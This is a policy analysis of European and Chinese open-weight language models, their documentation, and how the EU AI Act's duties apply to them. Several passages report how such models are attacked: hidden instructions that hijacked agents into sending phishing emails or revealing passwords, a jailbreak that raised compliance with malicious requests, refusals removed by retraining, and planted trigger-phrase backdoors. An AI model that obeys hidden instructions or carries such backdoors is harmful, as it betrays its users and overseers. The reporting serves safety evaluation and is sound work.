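Their ability to inspect the model is limited, though. Mistral presents Large 4 as auditable and says it has a clear lineage, but its help pages, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, state: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The Stanford researchers gave an earlier model, Medium 3, zero on all of the first 26 indicators, which cover data, computing power and energy. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists Large 3's training and testing data as undisclosed. Large 4 is a small improvement, since Mistral has revealed the number and type of chips and who owns the data centres, and has promised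 a detailed technical report. Anyone can now read Large 4's weights, but experts can learn much less from a trillion numbers than from the published text of a cipher, and they cannot yet reliably find a hidden behaviour in the weights.

In warning about Chinese models, Stock suggested that someone could alter an open model so that it leaks a company's secrets. That is possible, and a buyer who cannot see how a model was trained has no good way to rule it out, whether the model is Chinese or French. The two differ in who the buyer can sue and which government might pressure the developer. These are real advantages of a French model for a European customer, but they don't come from its openness.

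### What open weights add to the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired for a large group of governments, notes that open-weight models cannot be recalled, that their safeguards can be removed, and that people can use them where nobody monitors them. Mistral would therefore learn of misuse of Large 4 late or never, so its duty to report serious incidents would have little effect.

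Before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much the release would add to what people could already download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, on the assumption that somebody else would do so after release. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and in biology it added at most a little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to publish the model. The method is still sound, and it measures what a model can do for someone who has removed its refusals, which a refusal rate can't show.

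By this standard Large 4 looks less worrying than its advertising suggests. Two open models beat it on the cyber index, so an attacker looking for the best free tool already had a better one. Criminals have little reason to care where a model comes from, but a French hospital or defence ministry may refuse to run a Chinese one. A European open model that slightly trails the Chinese ones may therefore help some defenders a lot while giving attackers almost nothing new.

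The argument weakens as the model improves. Mistral reports that its gains from reinforcement learning are accelerating with no sign of levelling off. Once a European model is the best open model at hacking, each release would add to what every attacker can download, and Mistral's success at catching up would become a safety problem. The reasoning is also troubling because every developer can use it. Mistral can point to DeepSeek and DeepSeek can point to Z.ai, so the general capability of open models rises even though no single release adds much.

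Some protections might survive the release of a model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small, 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge and lost no other abilities that the researchers could detect, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. Nobody has shown that filtering works for a trillion-parameter model. It would also be of little use against hacking, because a model has to understand software flaws to find and repair them, and Mistral wants to sell that ability.

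So the useful decisions about cyber risk come before publication, namely how long to hold the weights back and what to test in the meantime. Three weeks was a short wait, particularly as Mistral was still making the model stronger. Orange Cyberdefense, a large French security company, plans to test Large 4 in depth after the weights are out, according to LeMagIT. But waiting longer would have put Mistral at a disadvantage, because its Chinese rival Moonshot had announced another strong open model for 4 November, and a lead in open-weight coding doesn't last long.

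### Documentation next to a closed model's

Anthropic publishes long reports called system cards with its main Claude models. They cover tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking and whether it behaves undesirably itself. The suspension of Fable 5 made more information public, including who had helped test its safeguards and which weakness led to the order.

State authorities were among the testers of Large 4, but outsiders do not know which ones, what they tried or what they found. The public has only a refusal rate, a set of ability scores and a general admission about attacks. The documentation gives more detail on topics useful to customers, including the architecture, hardware, languages and cost.

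Anyone with enough chips can now check Mistral's claims, while most of Anthropic's have to be taken on trust or from the few evaluators who get access. If independent laboratories test Large 4 thoroughly, the public could end up knowing more about its dangers than about Fable's. But those findings would come after the release, too late to change who has the model, whereas a closed developer that finds a serious fault can still withdraw its model the same day.

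### What the AI Office can still do

The AI Office's evaluators can download Large 4, test it without its safeguards, and compare the results with those of the Chinese open models. This would take few resources and build the independent skill that the Office lacks. The findings would also be useful for the next release, which, unlike Large 4, the Office can still influence.

The Office also has questions that only Mistral can answer: how much computation the training took, whether the company tested the final version or only the preview, whether anyone tried the model with its refusals removed, and who the state authorities were. No European developer is known to have received a formal letter like those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and Large 4 gives the Office a reason unrelated to nationality to send one. An American company that had published a model of this size, while admitting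 that it might help with real attacks, could expect to be asked the same questions.

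## Publicly funded European models and Chinese open-weight models run in Europe

Private investors own Mistral, which published the weights of Large 4 but not the training data. For more control, European governments can fund models and publish everything about how they were trained, or companies can download strong Chinese models and run them on servers in Europe.

### Three models built with public money

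Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, lead the Apertus project with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. At six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold. The team published the weights, the training code, checkpoints saved during training and the data preparation scripts.

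Most of the precautions the Apertus team describes concern the data. The researchers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including those that opted out after their text was collected. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information, and changed the training method so that the model seldom repeats passages word for word. These steps protect authors and people named in the data, but they do little to show whether the model could help an attacker. That is a small worry for a 70-billion-parameter model from 2025, because stronger open models were already available.

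OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, including Aleph Alpha, and is partly funded by the EU. Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026) puts its total budget at €37.4 million as of February 2025. The consortium released its first model on 3 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model was trained with 1,024 graphics chips on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, using about 10 trillion tokens, of which 80% were English, mathematics and code. That works out at about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, one-eighteenth of the 10^25 threshold. OpenEuroLLM has also started on a model with 32 billion parameters, which would need more than 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

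Almost everything about Prelude is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, including checkpoints, code, training logs and most of the data. The consortium is still preparing the data from the last training phase. KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) notes that the model card comes with the summary of training data that the AI Act requires.

The consortium also warns that Prelude is not "instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and never refuses a request. The lack of safeguards is less worrying because Prelude only continues text, is meant for researchers, and has only 9 billion parameters. A version with further training is due within weeks. OpenEuroLLM's goals also include safety evaluations in all official EU languages, which would help detect models that refuse a request in English but answer it in Estonian.

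The third project is much larger. In June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian firm Domyn, as the only winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages. Domyn's earlier models include two with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. By October the consortium was training the new model, according to a Politico report relayed by 观察者网.

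EUROPA's prize is computing time. European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) offers the winner up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. JUPITER, the largest machine in the network, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips with a peak speed near 10^15 operations a second, so 2.5% of it is 600 chips. If they ran all year at 35% of peak speed:

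600 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds × 0.35 ≈ 6.6 × 10^24

The same share of the network's other machines could bring the total to roughly 10^25, and Domyn may add its own hardware, so the total is too close to the threshold to predict whether EUROPA will cross it. The parameter count isn't enough to tell either, because the Commission encouraged designs that use only some of the parameters for each token. If EUROPA used 40 billion per token, it would reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

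This uncertainty matters because of how the funders worded their conditions. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists "full alignment with the EU AI Act" and open science, including open weights and architecture. It does not mention training data, and neither it nor the Commission's announcement names a safety test. Alignment with the Act would bring the full frontier duties only if the model exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the consortium could comply with little more than a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Domyn has signed the Code of Practice, but the Code's safety chapter applies only above the same threshold.

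| | Apertus 70B | Prelude 9B | EUROPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public support | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | Share of a €37.4 million project, partly paid by the EU | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 9 billion | More than 400 billion |
| Estimated training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 | Near 10^25, very uncertain |
| Published or promised | Weights, code, checkpoints, data scripts | Weights, code, checkpoints, logs, most of the data | Weights and architecture |
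| Safety work | Filtered data, less verbatim copying | None yet on the released model | Compliance with the AI Act |

The Commission picked the consortium, supplies its computers and would supervise the finished model, whereas it has no such ties to Mistral. European control is also limited here, since Domyn (2026) says it is building a supercomputer in partnership with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates.

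### What published training data lets outsiders check

Anyone with enough chips can question an open-weight model, retrain it and remove its refusals. Researchers who also have the training data can investigate why the model behaves as it does. They can search the data for benchmark questions, since a model that has already seen the answers scores too well. Mistral's refusal figures for Large 4 could be too high for the same reason. Researchers can also look for laboratory instructions on dangerous pathogens and, if they find any, restart training without them from an earlier checkpoint. They can search for documents planted on the web to make a model misbehave when it encounters a particular phrase, though they need some idea of what to look for.

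Few outsiders can use all of this, because searching 10 trillion tokens takes a large computer and repeating Prelude's training would take about a thousand chips. But a university can test a narrow suspicion on a sample of the data with far less computing power.

Andreas Liesenfeld, who writes for the European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open models are, applied this argument to Mistral Large 3 on the day of its release. Liesenfeld (2025) wrote that without documented data "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible", and he accused Mistral of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source. His claim about performance evaluation is too strong, because laboratories measure the abilities of closed models every week, although they cannot rule out that a model saw the test beforehand. His claim about compliance is stronger, because nobody can check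 a developer's statements on copyright or personal data against a dataset they can't see.

The European Open Source AI Index has 14 criteria, including data, weights, code, licence and documentation. Its assessment *Mistral Large 3* lists no information on the data used to train the base model. Several of the assessment's other entries link to documents about Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, so its judgments on code and papers are less reliable than the one on data. The index's full list from April 2026 has more than 120 models, seemingly ordered from most to least open. Apertus is fourth, the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are all above Mistral Large 3, and Qwen is near the bottom.

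None of the 14 criteria covers tests for dangerous capabilities. A high ranking shows that outsiders could examine a model thoroughly, but Prelude shows that a developer can publish nearly everything before doing any safety training.

### Why European firms run Chinese models

The best-documented European user of Chinese open-weight models is Ecosia, a German search engine that presents itself as environmentally friendly. In May 2026 it replaced OpenAI's models with Mistral's. Five months later it dropped Mistral for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi (TechNode's *Ecosia switches from Mistral to open-weight AI models* (2026)). Ecosia's chief executive, Christian Kroll, told Politico that Mistral's models were a year behind their competitors and that its servers were often overloaded (杨's *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (2026)). He also disliked the large share of nuclear power in French electricity,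 and did not regard a company that relies on international investors as truly sovereign. The change halved Ecosia's costs.

Ecosia uses the Chinese models through Melious, a European platform. When a European company hosts a model, users' requests need not go to China, and the developer cannot cut off access to that copy. Kroll thinks Europe missed the first phase of AI models and can now use open ones without spending billions on training.

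There does not seem to be a survey of how many other European firms have done the same. 虎嗅网 cites Eurostat figures showing that only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI of any kind in 2025. In the United States, a joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used, but that much of this use was hard to track. The report gives cost, customisation and near-frontier performance as the reasons for their wide use, and these should apply in Europe too. Even Mistral offers customers GLM alongside its own models. Some buyers still prefer the European supplier. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced a partnership with Mistral in September.

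### Who has tested the Chinese models, and for what

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published test results for DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Its testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read during simulated tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on American frontier models, and some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

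These figures are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since released several new models. The tester is also part of a government that wants American models to win. The experiment is still relevant to Ecosia, because a search assistant reads pages written by strangers, where an attacker would hide instructions. The jailbreak figure matters less for an open-weight model, since people who want to misuse one can retrain it.

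Mistral has an equally strong commercial stake in its test results. The refusal rates it measured varied widely among its Chinese rivals, which suggests that "Chinese models" is too broad a category for judging safeguards.

In *Europe, we have a problem* (2026), the French writer Tristan Mendès France tested whether models sold by Europe's "sovereign" providers repeat Chinese propaganda. He collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese to questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. GLM, as Mistral offers it, repeated propaganda or refused to answer 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English. Mistral's own model Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Mendès France was the sole author and classified the answers himself, and repeating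 propaganda is a different problem from helping with cyberattacks.

Even so, the result for Mistral Medium suggests that a model made in Paris can pick up the same bias. Mistral might have trained it on Chinese web pages, or on text that a Chinese model wrote. Outsiders can't tell which without the training data, which they could search if the model were as open as Apertus.

The EU has begun its own tests of Chinese open-weight models. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, is examining a couple of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is comparing Chinese, American and European systems. Because the weights are open, it runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers without having to ask the developers for access. An official told Politico that safety and security are not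 the main focus of the JRC's study. Neither body had published results by early December.

### Who owes the AI Act duties for a downloaded copy

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that the Act's duties apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Offering the weights for download counts as placing a model on the market. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, therefore has the same obligations to the Commission as Mistral has for a comparable model.

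The European host has far fewer duties. A company that runs an unmodified copy, as Melious does, or adapts the model only lightly does not become its provider. Ecosia has duties for the product it builds, such as telling users they are talking to an AI, but nobody in Europe has to check whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack. The Chinese developer must report serious incidents, but it may never hear about one on a server in Germany.

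The Commission could fine the developer or order it to stop offering the model in the EU. A fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe, and an order would not delete the copies that hosts already have. Models released before August 2025 are also still in their grace period. The Commission could close part of this enforcement gap by asking large hosts to report serious incidents with models whose developers it cannot effectively sanction, though that would put a new burden on the European firms it wants to encourage.

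### Would a European model replace a less tested one?

The best safety argument for funding European models is that companies will use some open model anyway, and they will be safer if a well-tested European one replaces a less tested one. This holds even if Europe does not reach the frontier and nobody bans foreign models. The House committee makes a similar recommendation for the United States, and its first heading is "Build the American Alternative".

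Replacing Chinese models with a European one improves safety only if the European model is better tested, and there is little evidence that it is. Outside tests of Large 4's safeguards are not public, Prelude has no safeguards yet, and the EUROPA consortium has not finished its model. Apertus and Prelude need little testing for dangerous capabilities because they are weak, but their weakness also makes Ecosia unlikely to switch to them from Qwen. A model good enough to replace the Chinese ones would need serious evaluation before anyone published its weights.

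A European model can also displace a safer one. When Ecosia left OpenAI for Mistral, it gave up a supplier that publishes far more about its safety tests. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers succeed in hijacking 12% of agents built on a Chinese model, 1% of those on an American service and 4% of those on a new European model. Switching to the European model would then cut the risk by eight percentage points for a customer leaving the Chinese model and raise it by three for one leaving the American service. The new model would make its customers safer on average only if more than about 27% of them came from Chinese models. The real percentages are unknown, but a government that promotes a European model mainly as a way out of dependence on America would attract the customers for whom switching is worst for safety.

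The evidence on customers' choices is a handful of announcements. Ecosia's second change replaced a European model with Chinese ones because of quality and price, which a safety test would not have altered. Mozilla's partnership suggests a shift in the opposite direction, although it is unclear which models Firefox users would otherwise have had. Replacing one model with another can protect a hospital or a search engine from a badly behaved model, but it cannot reduce what attackers can download.

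Better evidence would be inexpensive to gather. The JRC already has Chinese, American and European systems in one study and could run the same hijacking and jailbreak tests on all of them. Hosts such as Melious know which models their customers stop using and which they switch to. Funders could also make independent testing before release a condition of support, regardless of how much compute a model was trained with. They have a new opportunity to do so with the European Future AI Lab, a joint frontier laboratory that European countries have agreed to set up with more than €1 billion of initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*).
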